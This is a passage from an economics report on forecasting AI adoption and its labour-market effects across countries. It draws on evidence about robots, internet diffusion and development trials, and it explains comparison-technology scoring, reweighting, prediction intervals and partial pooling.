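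Acemoglu and Restrepo's American estimate is negative for every period they tried, but the largest loss is more than double the smallest. The loss per extra robot per thousand workers was 0.39 points for 1990 to 2007, 0.25 for 1990 to 2014 and 0.59 for 2000 to 2007.

In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that countries adopt more robots when their workforces age quickly, because middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. The pattern appears in the latest figures, from the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. In 2024 South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, Germany 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307. The world average was 132.

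Ageing could also explain why robots cost fewer jobs in some countries. If a welder retires and nobody applies for the post, a robot that fills it displaces no one. Economists have tested whether ageing leads to robot adoption much more thoroughly than whether it makes robots less harmful to employment. The closest evidence is a 2020 study by Robert Dekle, which used ageing to predict which Japanese industries would adopt robots and found that those robots raised employment. China is a reason for caution, because Giuntella and colleagues found job losses there even though the IFR expects labour shortages to keep driving demand for robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

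**Worker representation.** Dauth and colleagues divided Germany into areas with high and low union membership. An extra robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by 0.26 percent where unions were strong and by 0.75 percent where they were weak. Robots also made factories more likely to keep their existing workers, and this effect was about twice as large in the strongly unionised areas.

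This fits the idea that unions and works councils push employers to retrain people rather than dismiss them. But the gap between the two estimates is only about as large as its margin of error, so it could be chance. The economists also warn that the areas may differ in other ways. Adachi and colleagues suggest that long-term contracts and company-wide unions made Japanese workers less hostile to robots, but they offer this as a reason for Japan's early adoption and don't test its effect on jobs.

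A country that builds robots gains jobs from selling them. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, calls Japan's experience peculiar partly because the country makes its own robots. Adachi and colleagues tested whether these jobs explained the rise in employment by excluding workers in robot-making plants from their figures, and employment still rose.

A country may gain jobs at its competitors' expense if robots help it win customers abroad. Adachi and colleagues found no evidence of this in Japan. When robots became 1 percent cheaper, an industry's sales at home rose by 0.8 percent, while its exports did not change significantly. In Germany, robots in the car industry, a major exporter, accounted for most of the gain in service jobs. Dauth and colleagues think trade may have made the gains there larger, but they did not test this directly.

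None of these tests explains why American services shrank while German ones grew. Ageing and worker representation are plausible reasons to expect a milder effect, but there is too little evidence on either to estimate how much milder.

### Why a local effect is not a national one

The American estimate of six jobs per robot comes from comparing exposed areas with other areas, so it leaves out any effect robots had on all areas at once.

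Suppose a country has two towns with 100 workers each, and only one of them makes cars. Robots replace four workers in the car town, but cheaper cars leave people with more to spend, which adds one job in each town. The car town loses three jobs and the other town gains one, so an economist comparing them finds an effect of minus four jobs, while the country has lost two. Now suppose that cheaper cars add three jobs in each town instead. The car town loses one job and the other gains three, so the comparison still gives minus four, but the country has gained two jobs.

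Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore needed a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effect from the local one. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and that robots cut costs by 30 percent. On these assumptions, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, about half the local effect, which amounts to 3.3 fewer jobs per robot. They advise more caution about the national figure than about the local one.

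The German and Japanese estimates also come from comparing areas. The estimate of zero for Germany means that areas with many robots did about as well as areas with few, so the country as a whole could have gained or lost.

### The forecast that Germany and Japan would have received

A forecaster who had only the American results could have applied them to Germany, where robot use rose by about 4.6 per thousand workers, or roughly 110,000 robots, between 1994 and 2014. The national American estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot implies a loss of about 370,000 jobs. The local estimate, which she might easily have used by mistake, implies a loss of more than 650,000. With either estimate, she would also have predicted lower wages.

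Scaling up the figures from Dauth and colleagues gives about 190,000 lost factory jobs and slightly more new jobs elsewhere. She would have been right to warn about factories, but a government that acted on her estimate of total job losses might have prepared for mass unemployment when the main problem was that young people could no longer count on factory work.

The American estimates of how robots affect jobs and pay have the wrong sign for Japan. An extra robot per thousand workers raised an area's employment by 1.9 percent in Japan but reduced it by 1.7 percent in a comparable American calculation. An American official who relied on Japan's experience would have made an equally bad mistake, forecasting more jobs and higher pay in Detroit.

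The number of robots is hard to forecast too. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group published an aggressive scenario in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that this would mean 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers and an employment rate 1 percentage point lower.

The world's stock did grow quickly, reaching 5 million in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. A decade earlier it was about 1.5 million. But about 8 percent of American workers are in manufacturing, so the 2024 US density of 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers is only about 2.5 per thousand workers overall. America's entire stock is less than half the increase in the scenario, largely because so many new robots went to China, which accounted for 59 percent of the world's installations in 2025.

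Measures of robot adoption can change greatly when the employment data behind them are revised. The IFR reported that China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, more than Germany. For 2024 it reported only 166, even though China installed another 295,000 robots that year, because the IFR had switched to updated employment data that counted more Chinese manufacturing workers. A forecaster who used the older figure would have thought that Chinese factories were about as automated as German ones, when they had little more than a third as many robots per worker.

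### Losing jobs to robots in another country

Robots in the United States can displace workers in Mexico, where many factories make parts and goods for American buyers. If robots make it cheaper to produce these in Ohio, the buyer may stop ordering from Mexico. Some Mexican workers then lose their jobs, while most of the productivity gains go to American firms and their customers. A forecaster who looked only at Mexico's own factories might expect robots to have little effect in either direction, because Mexico had only 62 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024.

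Faber tested this by identifying the Mexican areas that specialised in industries where American factories were installing robots. Employment fell in the more exposed areas, and he traced the loss to weaker exports. Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler (2019) also found that American robots slowed the growth of Mexican exports, but total factory employment did not fall in their data. It fell in areas where robots could do much of the existing work and rose in others. The two studies' findings are therefore closer on trade than on jobs.

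Robots in rich countries can also help suppliers in poorer countries. Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that when an industry in a rich country used more robots, it bought more from poorer countries, because it was producing more and needed more materials and parts. Its sales to those countries rose even more. A Mexican factory making components that robots can't yet assemble cheaply may gain orders, while one that does the welding may lose them.

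To forecast AI's effects on a country that sells office work abroad, as the Philippines does through its call centres, a forecaster has to consider both the country's own firms and their foreign customers. She needs to estimate how much AI each group will use, and whether the customers will still need to buy the work.

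## Choosing which past technologies to compare with AI

Phones spread quickly in poor countries and put few people out of work. Robots went mostly to countries with large factories and cut employment in some of them. A ministry can therefore get a hopeful or a worrying forecast for AI just by choosing which of the two to compare it with.

The World Bank's projections of AI use show how much the choice of comparison matters. In the version its economists think most likely, the share of people using ChatGPT follows a curve like the internet's and reaches 95 percent in high-income countries and 75 percent in low- and middle-income ones by 2055. The gap between the two groups first grows, from 24 percentage points today to 46 in 2035. In another version, use rises in a straight line to 95 percent in both groups by 2055, so the gap shrinks every year.

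### Fixing the set before seeing the forecast

A forecaster who sees the results first will be tempted to keep the comparisons that give the answer she expected. The equations for adoption lags, for example, put the arrival of a technology from 2022 anywhere from 1.6 to 10.9 years after its invention, and she could defend either figure afterwards. She can protect herself by working in this order:

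1. Name the country, the form of AI and the quantity to forecast, such as the share of Kenyan firms using AI agents in 2032.
2. Write down the features that past evidence links to that quantity.
3. List the candidate technologies, including some that failed.
4. Ask two people to score each one separately, as it looked when it was new.
5. Decide how many of the closest matches to keep, then date the document and give a colleague a copy.
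6. Make the forecast, repeat it with each technology left out in turn, and publish all the results.

Hindsight is the main danger in step 4. Someone who knows that mobile phones reached nearly everyone will probably score them as cheap, but the early ones were expensive tools for business people. Step 6 tests whether the forecast depends on a single past technology. If dropping the internet from the comparison halves the predicted use of AI, the forecast depends mostly on the internet.

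### Failed technologies drop out

Long data sets mostly cover technologies that succeeded, since few statistical offices keep decades of figures on a product that disappeared. The label "general-purpose technology" also favors successes, because economists usually apply it after a technology has changed the economy.

Comparing AI only with technologies that succeeded leaves out cases like the satellite phone company Iridium. It began selling service in November 1998, and its phones worked almost anywhere on Earth without landlines or local masts. An adviser looking for the next case of leapfrogging could easily have chosen it. But a handset cost about $3,000, ordinary mobile networks were spreading fast, and Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

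Suppose ten technologies look equally promising four years after launch. Four are each eventually used by 40 percent of firms, and the other six by 5 percent. A forecaster who can find data only on the four successes will predict 40 percent for the next promising technology. The average for all ten is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 5, or 19 percent.

To find technologies that failed to spread, a forecaster can use lists that people wrote before they knew the outcome. For example, *MIT Technology Review* has named ten promising technologies in most years since 2001. The forecaster can count how many entries on the lists from the 2000s spread.

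The correction matters less for consumer chatbots, which have large numbers of users in rich countries and so have passed the point at which many products fail. Forecasters should compare them with technologies that were equally popular at the same age. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, and AI-driven machines are at an earlier stage, so forecasters should give more weight to the possibility that they stall in some countries.

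### Scoring the candidates

AI is too varied to score as one technology. In *Who adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytliková and colleagues (2026) linked surveys of Danish firms to records of their employees. Firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt core AI, while firms with many graduates in other subjects were more likely to adopt generative AI. Consumer chatbots, agents inside firms and AI-driven machines differ even more. Home and business use of the internet also need separate scores, because a family changes little about how it lives when it goes online, whereas a firm may have to redesign its work.

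The table gives one possible scoring for a middle-income country where most people were already online when chatbots arrived. A score of 1 means low, 2 medium and 3 high.

| Feature on arrival | Mobile phones | Mobile money | Internet at home | Internet in firms | Robots | Chatbots | AI agents in firms | AI-driven machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
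| Infrastructure still to build | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Skill needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Reorganisation needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Network effects | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces workers rather than assisting them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Can be supplied from abroad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Foreign suppliers control it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

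A technology has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Phones have them, since a phone is useless if nobody else has one, but a chatbot can help someone even if their neighbours have never heard of it.

Supply and control are separate features because a country can import a technology and still control it. A factory that buys a Japanese robot owns it and can keep running it even if the maker raises its prices, whereas a firm that subscribes to a foreign AI model depends on the supplier every day. Many firms are in that position, according to a survey that RIETI describes, in which subscriptions, services and training made up 65 percent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 percent at large ones. A country can reduce its dependence by running open models, which anyone may download, on its own computers. But the World Bank finds that open models have been a shrinking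 share of notable new releases since 2020.

A simple measure of how far a past technology is from a form of AI is:

distance = sum over features of |score of the AI − score of the past technology|

With eight features, the distance runs from 0 for identical scores to 16 for opposite ones.

| | Mobile phones | Mobile money | Internet at home | Internet in firms | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
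| Chatbots | 10 | 8 | **7** | 10 | 11 |
| AI agents in firms | 13 | 13 | 10 | 5 | **4** |
| AI-driven machines | 11 | 11 | 8 | 5 | **2** |

### Three kinds of AI, three precedents

Chatbots most closely resemble the internet at home, which supports the World Bank's choice of curve for ChatGPT. The match is loose, mainly because chatbots needed no new network and were useful without other users. Both differences suggest a faster start than the internet had. In a poor country where most people are still offline, chatbots' infrastructure score rises from 1 to 3 and their distance from the home internet falls from 7 to 5. Chatbots should therefore follow the internet's slow path most closely in the poorest countries.

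An AI service's design can change which past technology it most resembles. Ask Viamo Anything, one of the services the World Bank describes, answers spoken questions over an ordinary voice call. Callers need neither a smartphone nor the ability to read, so its closest precedent is the basic mobile phone.

For agents inside firms, robots are a slightly closer match than the internet in firms, but the order depends on how far agents replace workers. If agents mostly assist workers, and their score for replacing them drops from 3 to 2, the internet in firms becomes the closest match. A forecaster should use both precedents, for different purposes. American firms' experience with computers suggests that much of the productivity gain will depend on good management. The evidence on robots suggests that employment could move in either direction.

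AI-driven machines resemble industrial robots on almost every feature, and they matter most to countries where people work mainly with their hands. In a World Bank model, AI could affect 25 percent of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 if 2.5 percent of the occupations it can't do yet become exposed each year. If a breakthrough in physical AI raises that rate to 10 percent, the share could pass half.

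Those figures estimate what AI could do. Robots could have done much of the factory work in Mexico too, but in 2024 Mexico still had fewer than half as many robots per manufacturing worker as the world average. A forecast for AI-driven machines should therefore assume that cheap labour will delay their use, even if the machines improve quickly.

### Lessons from other business technologies

*AI Adoption in Developing Countries: Lessons from the Adoption of other Advanced Digital Technologies*, by Xavier Cirera, Diego Comin, Marcio Cruz and Kyungmin Lee, covers firms' experience with earlier digital tools. It is a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report. Its set of comparison technologies is narrower than the one scored above, which suits a forecast of how firms will use AI.

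The 2026 report cites this group's research mainly for its finding that firms in low- and middle-income countries increasingly have access to sophisticated technologies but use them less intensively than firms in rich countries do. The evidence comes from the Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey, which Cirera and colleagues also used to study firms in 11 countries.

Other research also finds that firms adopt digital tools in a sequence. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a study of firms in 15 OECD countries, reports that advanced tools tend to build on simpler ones. In Latin America, firms that took up AI or cloud computing had often started with a website, online sales and fast broadband, according to *Exploring the Drivers and Performance Impacts of Advanced Digital Technologies*. The share of a country's firms that already have the simpler tools is therefore a better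 starting point for forecasting their adoption of AI than the share of its people who have tried a chatbot.

Not every firm has to follow this sequence. For example, a shopkeeper can ask a chatbot for advice without ever having had a website. The sequence matters more for AI agents, which need digital records to work on.

### The case for the usual delays

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread at a pace similar to that of past technologies. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods and capabilities, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which those products are widely adopted. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the three stages with legal work. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens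 when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Invention can speed up without the other two stages keeping pace, because firms still have to change how they work.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of American firms were using AI around the start of 2026. Of those, 57 percent used it in three or fewer parts of the business.

Low early use of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, is also weaker evidence than it seems that people are slow to change their habits. About a year after companies began releasing these models, 7 percent of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1 percent of its free users used them on a given day. The technology publisher O'Reilly carried these figures as proof that habits change slowly, but users had to pick the model from a menu. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5,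 which switches to reasoning automatically, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that daily use had risen to 24 percent of paying users and 7 percent of free users. Better product design removed much of the delay without anyone having to learn a new way of working.

### The case for a faster spread

The opposing argument is that electricity needed power stations and wiring, while a chatbot needs a phone or computer that many people already own. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says AI is spreading faster than electricity and the internet did. That is well established for first use but much less clear for intensive use, where rich countries are far ahead.

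The second argument is that AI itself improves unusually fast. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured this with 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges counted the AI's work as a success if it was at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

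In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 6 of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, more than six times the earlier rate, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That score is probably already out of date, because in November 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, and reported improvements in coding, reasoning and vision in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

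Some of the rise comes from better tools and review rather than better models. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the work. This part of the gain still counts, because firms can do the same, but it shows that even an AI agent needs complements.

The index also leaves out much of what employees do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that require dealing with people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI can take over a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

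A forecaster can use these limits to decide where to expect the delays seen with earlier technologies. A client who hires a freelancer online only sends a brief and receives a file, so they can switch to an AI agent without reorganising anything. Countries that sell a lot of freelance work abroad could therefore be affected early. A bank that wants agents to handle loan applications has to connect its records, change its controls and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so the history of computers in firms is still the better guide for that kind of work.

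Cost may delay the switch to AI in low-wage countries, even for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. That is below the $200 median price in the index, but a client whose local designer charges $60 might save nothing by using AI.

Rapid improvement may also hurt latecomers less than it did with earlier technologies. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country that adopts late stays behind partly because its best machines are older. A firm that first subscribes to an AI service in 2032 can get the 2032 version on its first day, unless suppliers withhold their best models from the firm's country or charge more than the firm can pay.

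Side effects are harder to predict from any list of features. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. The scores will also go out of date. An agent that needs a skilled operator this year may not need one next year, so a forecaster should score AI again each time she updates the forecast and keep the old scores so others can see what changed.

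## Carrying an estimate from one country to another

A forecaster who uses computers in firms as a precedent for AI agents needs numbers for her own country, but economists measured the effects of computers in other countries. She has to transport their estimates, which means adjusting an effect measured in one country to predict the effect in another.

### Reweighting by type of firm

The simplest adjustment allows for the fact that countries have different mixes of firms or workers. Researchers measure the effect on each type in country A, and the forecaster averages those effects using country B's mix:

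effect in B = sum over types of (effect on that type in A × that type's share in B)

Suppose researchers in A find the following gains from AI agents.

| Type of firm | Gain in output, measured in A | Share of A's output | Share of B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, digital records | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Small, digital records | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Paper records | 1% | 10% | 60% |

The gain for the whole of A is 6 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 7.3 percent. The formula gives 1 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8 percent for B, so a ministry in B that copied A's figure would expect more than twice the true gain. Forecasting percentage gains in output requires shares of output, while forecasting jobs requires shares of workers.

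Even if the study in A is sound, the method works only under two conditions, which *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) states formally. First, after the forecaster adjusts for firm type, the countries must not differ in any unmeasured way that changes the effect. If power cuts in B halve the gain in every type of firm, the true figure is 1.4 percent, and the forecaster can't learn this from A's data. Second, every type of firm in B must also be present in A.

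For example, if A had no paper-based firms, researchers could measure only the gains of 10 and 4 percent, and the formula for B would give 2.2 percent plus 60 percent of an unknown number. If the forecaster dropped the missing type and scaled up the other shares to total 100 percent, she would get 5.5 percent, about twice the true gain. She would do better to give a range. If she assumed that paper-based firms gain somewhere between nothing and the 4 percent of small digital firms, the gain in B would be between 2.2 and 4.6 percent.

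Differences in law cause the same problem as missing types, because no firm in A operates under B's labour law, no matter how finely the forecaster divides A's firms.

### Why the first studies mislead

Allcott tested reweighting on trials of letters that the company Opower mails to households. The letters compare each household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had run 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used household records from the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the next 101, adjusting for differences such as electric heating and house size.

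The later trials saved 1.26 percent of electricity on average. Reweighting overpredicted this saving by 0.41 percentage points. A second method, which adjusted the average in proportion to each difference, overpredicted it by 0.66 points, a larger error than with no adjustment. Homes with electric heating tend to save more, and the later sites had more of them, so the second method raised the prediction when the true saving was lower.

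Part of the explanation is which utilities joined first. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more to the letter. Utilities also tended to start with heavy users, who have more to cut. Allcott calls this site selection bias, which arises when the places that host studies differ systematically from the places where people want to apply the results. On characteristics such as income, size and ownership, 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the first ten, so the second condition failed too.

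This happened with one standard letter in one country, and AI tools vary much more. A company that lets researchers give an AI tool to a random half of its staff is also probably better organised than most. Allcott found a similar pattern in microcredit, or small loans to poor households. Only about 2 percent of 1,903 lenders worldwide had worked with researchers on randomised trials, and those lenders were older and larger than the rest and spent less per borrower. The bias can also run the other way, since a well-run firm may already have made many of the improvements AI would bring.

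Prediction gets harder still when programmes differ as well as places. Vivalt (2020) used 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme, such as school meals or cash payments to families, to examine how well studies of one kind of programme predict the result of another study of that kind. According to Vivalt's later summary in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (2025), a forecaster who uses the average of past studies will get the direction of the next effect right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The typical error is 2.5 times the average effect, so if past programmes raised test scores by 2 points on average, the forecast for the next would typically be off by 5.

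Some results carry over much better than others. In an earlier version of the analysis in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) could predict the direction of the effect at least 90 percent of the time for bed nets and malaria, and for school enrolment when families received cash on conditions such as attendance. For microcredit, the figure was barely above 50 percent for most outcomes. A bed net works much the same way wherever mosquitoes bite at night, while a loan pays off only if the borrower can find customers. By that reasoning, AI's effect on how long a task takes should carry over better than its effect on jobs, which also depends on prices, rules and demand.

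Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics. A ministry planning its own AI service should expect a smaller effect than a university pilot achieved.

### Five countries and a sixth

Studies from several countries let a forecaster measure how much a technology's effect varies between countries, which a study of one country can't do. Suppose economists have estimated how one technology changed the employment rate in five countries, and found effects of −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, each with a standard error of 0.1. (A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth through chance alone.) What effect should a ministry in a sixth country expect?

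If the ministry relies on the first country, the estimate is −0.4, with a usual 95 percent range of about −0.6 to −0.2. That range excludes the results of all four other countries because it describes the uncertainty about the first country only.

The average of the five is 0.02. If the ministry assumes that the effect is the same everywhere and the estimates differ only by chance, the standard error of the average is 0.1 ÷ √5, or 0.045, and the range is −0.07 to 0.11. It would conclude that the technology has almost no effect on jobs, although it eliminated many in one country and added many in another.

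The correct approach separates luck from real differences. The variance of the five estimates is 0.092. Chance accounts for 0.1², or 0.01, leaving 0.082 for real differences between countries, which is a spread of 0.29. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new country is expected to fall, uses both that spread and the uncertainty about the average:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(spread² + standard error of the average²)

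Here the standard error of the average is √(0.092 ÷ 5), or 0.14, and t is 3.18, which is large because there are only five countries. The interval is 0.02 ± 3.18 × 0.32, or about −1.0 to 1.0, so the ministry can't yet predict even the direction of the effect.

Adding more countries would narrow the interval only up to a point. With thirty countries and the same spread, it would still run from about −0.6 to 0.6, because the countries really do differ. To narrow it further, the forecaster has to explain why the countries differ.

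People find ranges like this hard to accept. In experiments that Vivalt describes, policymakers, development bank staff and researchers saw study results and then estimated a programme's effect. Their ranges were 31 percent narrower than the evidence justified.

The same arithmetic improves the estimate for a country that has its own study. Part of the first country's −0.4 may be bad luck, so a forecaster should move it some way towards the average of the others, a method called partial pooling. How far depends on how noisy the study is:

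weight on the average = standard error² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

For the first country, the weight on the average is 0.01 ÷ 0.092, or 11 percent, so its estimate moves only from −0.4 to −0.35. If its study had a standard error of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the weight would be 52 percent and the estimate would move to about −0.18. A country with no study gets the average as its estimate, with the full prediction interval around it.

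In *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, Meager (2019) applied partial pooling to seven randomised trials, from Bosnia to the Philippines. Meager estimated that about 60 percent of the variation in results was chance, so the countries were more alike than economists had thought. Access to loans raised household business profits by about $7 every two weeks on average, from a base of about $95, but there was a 25 percent chance that profits would fall in the next place to expand access. The 95 percent prediction interval for that place was almost three times as wide as the interval from treating all seven trials as one.

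Meager's data also show the limits of reweighting, because knowing a household's type was enough to predict the loans' effect on profit for one group but not for the other. Among households with no business before the loans arrived, the effect was almost exactly zero in every trial that could measure it. Among those that already had a business, it was larger on average but varied greatly between countries. These households gained a lot in India, but a forecaster who applied that gain to every other country would have been badly wrong about some.

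A prediction interval assumes that the new country is comparable to those already studied, meaning that before seeing any results, the forecaster has no reason to expect its result to be higher or lower than theirs. If the five countries are rich and the sixth is poor, she has such a reason, and the interval may be centred in the wrong place.

Some of the differences between countries' estimates may also come from the methods researchers used. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, an analysis of 86 sets of social science studies that tested the same hypotheses in different ways, found that results varied less between populations than between study designs and methods of analysis. Estimates of the effects of robots in Japan, for instance, changed with the method economists used. Before pooling estimates from several countries, a forecaster should therefore look for ones made with the same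 method, or reanalyse the data with a single method.

### Weak evidence from home or strong evidence from abroad

Suppose the ministry in the sixth country has its own study, which simply compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. The study is biased because better-run firms adopt AI sooner. But economists trained to prefer randomised trials would often be wrong to ignore it in favour of trials from abroad.

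In the five-country example, the foreign average has a typical error of 0.32. If the local study has a bias of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1, its typical error is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22, so it predicts better despite its bias. With a bias of 0.4, its typical error would be 0.41, and the foreign average would predict better. A single foreign trial, however rigorous, has a typical error of 0.42, because both the country that ran it and the country applying its result may be far from the average.

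*Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) compares non-experimental evidence from the same place with experiments from elsewhere, for microcredit, migration and education. The local non-experimental evidence predicted effects better. Adding more experiments reduced this advantage but did not necessarily reverse it. *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (Pritchett, 2021) examines how much more children learn in private schools than in public ones. Predicting each country's effect from only the rigorous studies produced errors three times as large as using the country's own biased figures. This calculation needed assumptions about the size of the bias, because nobody knows the true effect in each country.

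Allcott's electricity trials suggest the opposite, since trials from other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. The two findings are compatible because which estimate is better depends on whether the bias in the local one is larger than the differences between places. Savings from the letter ranged only from 0.5 to 2.6 percent of electricity use, and a mild winter, which a non-experimental estimate could mistake for savings, can change a household's use by more than that.

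For AI in firms, the bias from comparing users with non-users at home and the difference in effects between countries are probably both large. One adjustment cut Röller and Waverman's estimate for telephones by nearly two-thirds, which shows how big the bias can be. A forecaster can estimate the likely bias from countries that have both a randomised trial and a simple comparison of users with non-users, then combine the home and foreign figures, weighting each in inverse proportion to its squared error. If the error is 0.22 for the home study and 0.32 for the foreign one, the home study gets about two-thirds of the weight.

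Officials tend to prefer local evidence. Vivalt and two colleagues asked 156 policy professionals to choose between hypothetical programmes backed by different kinds of study. The respondents would accept an estimated impact 6.7 percentage points smaller to have evidence from their own country instead of another region, but only 4.8 points smaller to have an experiment instead of an observational study.

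### Few countries, and countries that affect one another

Five countries are also too few to measure the spread itself precisely. In the example, the best estimate is 0.29, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.15 to 0.87. Meager had seven trials, which differed in at least seven ways that might matter, including interest rates that ranged from 12 to 100 percent a year. Seven trials were enough to rank the differences by how well they predicted the results, but not to estimate the effect of any one of them.

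Countries that trade heavily or share rules also provide less information than their number suggests, because the same shocks hit them all. The number of independent countries they are worth is roughly:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If the results from ten European countries have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they give a forecaster roughly as much information about the average as results from 1.8 unrelated countries. Adding an eleventh European country would barely help, but adding Kenya or Vietnam could help a lot.

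Countries can also affect one another directly, as when American robots reduced orders for Mexican factories. If AI in American companies took work from Filipino call centres, an economist who related each country's jobs only to its own use of AI would see jobs disappear in a country with little AI, and might conclude that AI protects employment. She can reduce the problem by also measuring AI use among each country's foreign customers, weighted by their share of its exports.

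Spillovers also distort trials inside a country. Suppose 100 translators share 1,000 jobs a month, ten each, and researchers give an AI tool to half of them. Those with the tool work faster and win 12 jobs each, leaving the others with 8. Comparing the two groups suggests that the tool raises a translator's work by half, but the total is still 1,000 jobs, and if everyone gets the tool they will all be back at ten. In five of Meager's seven trials, researchers randomly chose whole communities rather than individuals, which lets a study pick up effects on neighbours but not on a whole country.

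A forecaster has to convert local estimates into national ones before she averages them. In the United States, the national job loss from robots was about half the local one, but she can't apply that ratio everywhere. In a small country that exports most of its cars, most of the customers who benefit from lower prices live abroad, so their extra spending offsets less of the job loss at home. If the national effect is between 0.3 and 0.8 times a local effect of −0.4, it lies between −0.12 and −0.32, and the forecast should include that extra uncertainty.

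### Leaving out one country at a time

A forecaster can check her method before any new country reports its results by predicting each country's effect from the others and comparing the prediction with what happened there. The table does this for the five-country example with two methods. The first uses the average of the other four countries, and the second also uses a score from 1 to 5 for how far labour arrangements push firms to retrain their staff. The five countries score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

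| Country | Measured effect | Average of the other four | Prediction using the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Second | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Third | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Fifth | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

The average gets the direction wrong for all four countries that had an effect, and its typical error is 0.34, compared with 0.27 if she predicted zero every time. Some of this is arithmetic, since removing a country with a large loss always raises the average of the others. But a method that is no more accurate than predicting no effect isn't ready to use. The score reduces the typical error to 0.06.

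That success may be due to chance. Five countries can be ranked in 120 ways, so a meaningless score will match the order of the effects exactly, or exactly reverse it, about once in 60 tries. A forecaster who tests 40 unrelated features has roughly an even chance of finding at least one such match. If she picked the score after seeing all five results, leaving a country out doesn't protect her against a chance match, because that country had already influenced her choice. She should either choose her features in advance, as with the comparison set, or repeat the whole search each time she removes a country.

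Real data give more modest results. In *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, a blog post about an early version of the same research, Vivalt predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same programme and outcome. When the prediction was 1 unit higher, the actual result was 0.6 to 0.7 units higher on average. The predictions were therefore informative, but they left most of the variation between studies unexplained.

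Meager also dropped each microcredit trial in turn to check whether the average depended on any one of them, and found that it didn't. An average can pass that check and still predict individual countries badly, so a forecaster needs both tests.

Neither can detect a problem that all the countries in the data share. Allcott predicted each of the ten early electricity sites from the other nine, and a more flexible model cut the typical error by about 5 percent. But all ten had joined early, so the exercise couldn't reveal that later sites would save less. A forecaster working for a low-income country should therefore remove all the low-income countries at once and predict them from the richer ones, because her own forecast also goes from richer countries to a poorer one. If her data include no low-income countries, she can't run this test, and her range should be wider than the formula gives.

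## Measuring how much AI each country uses

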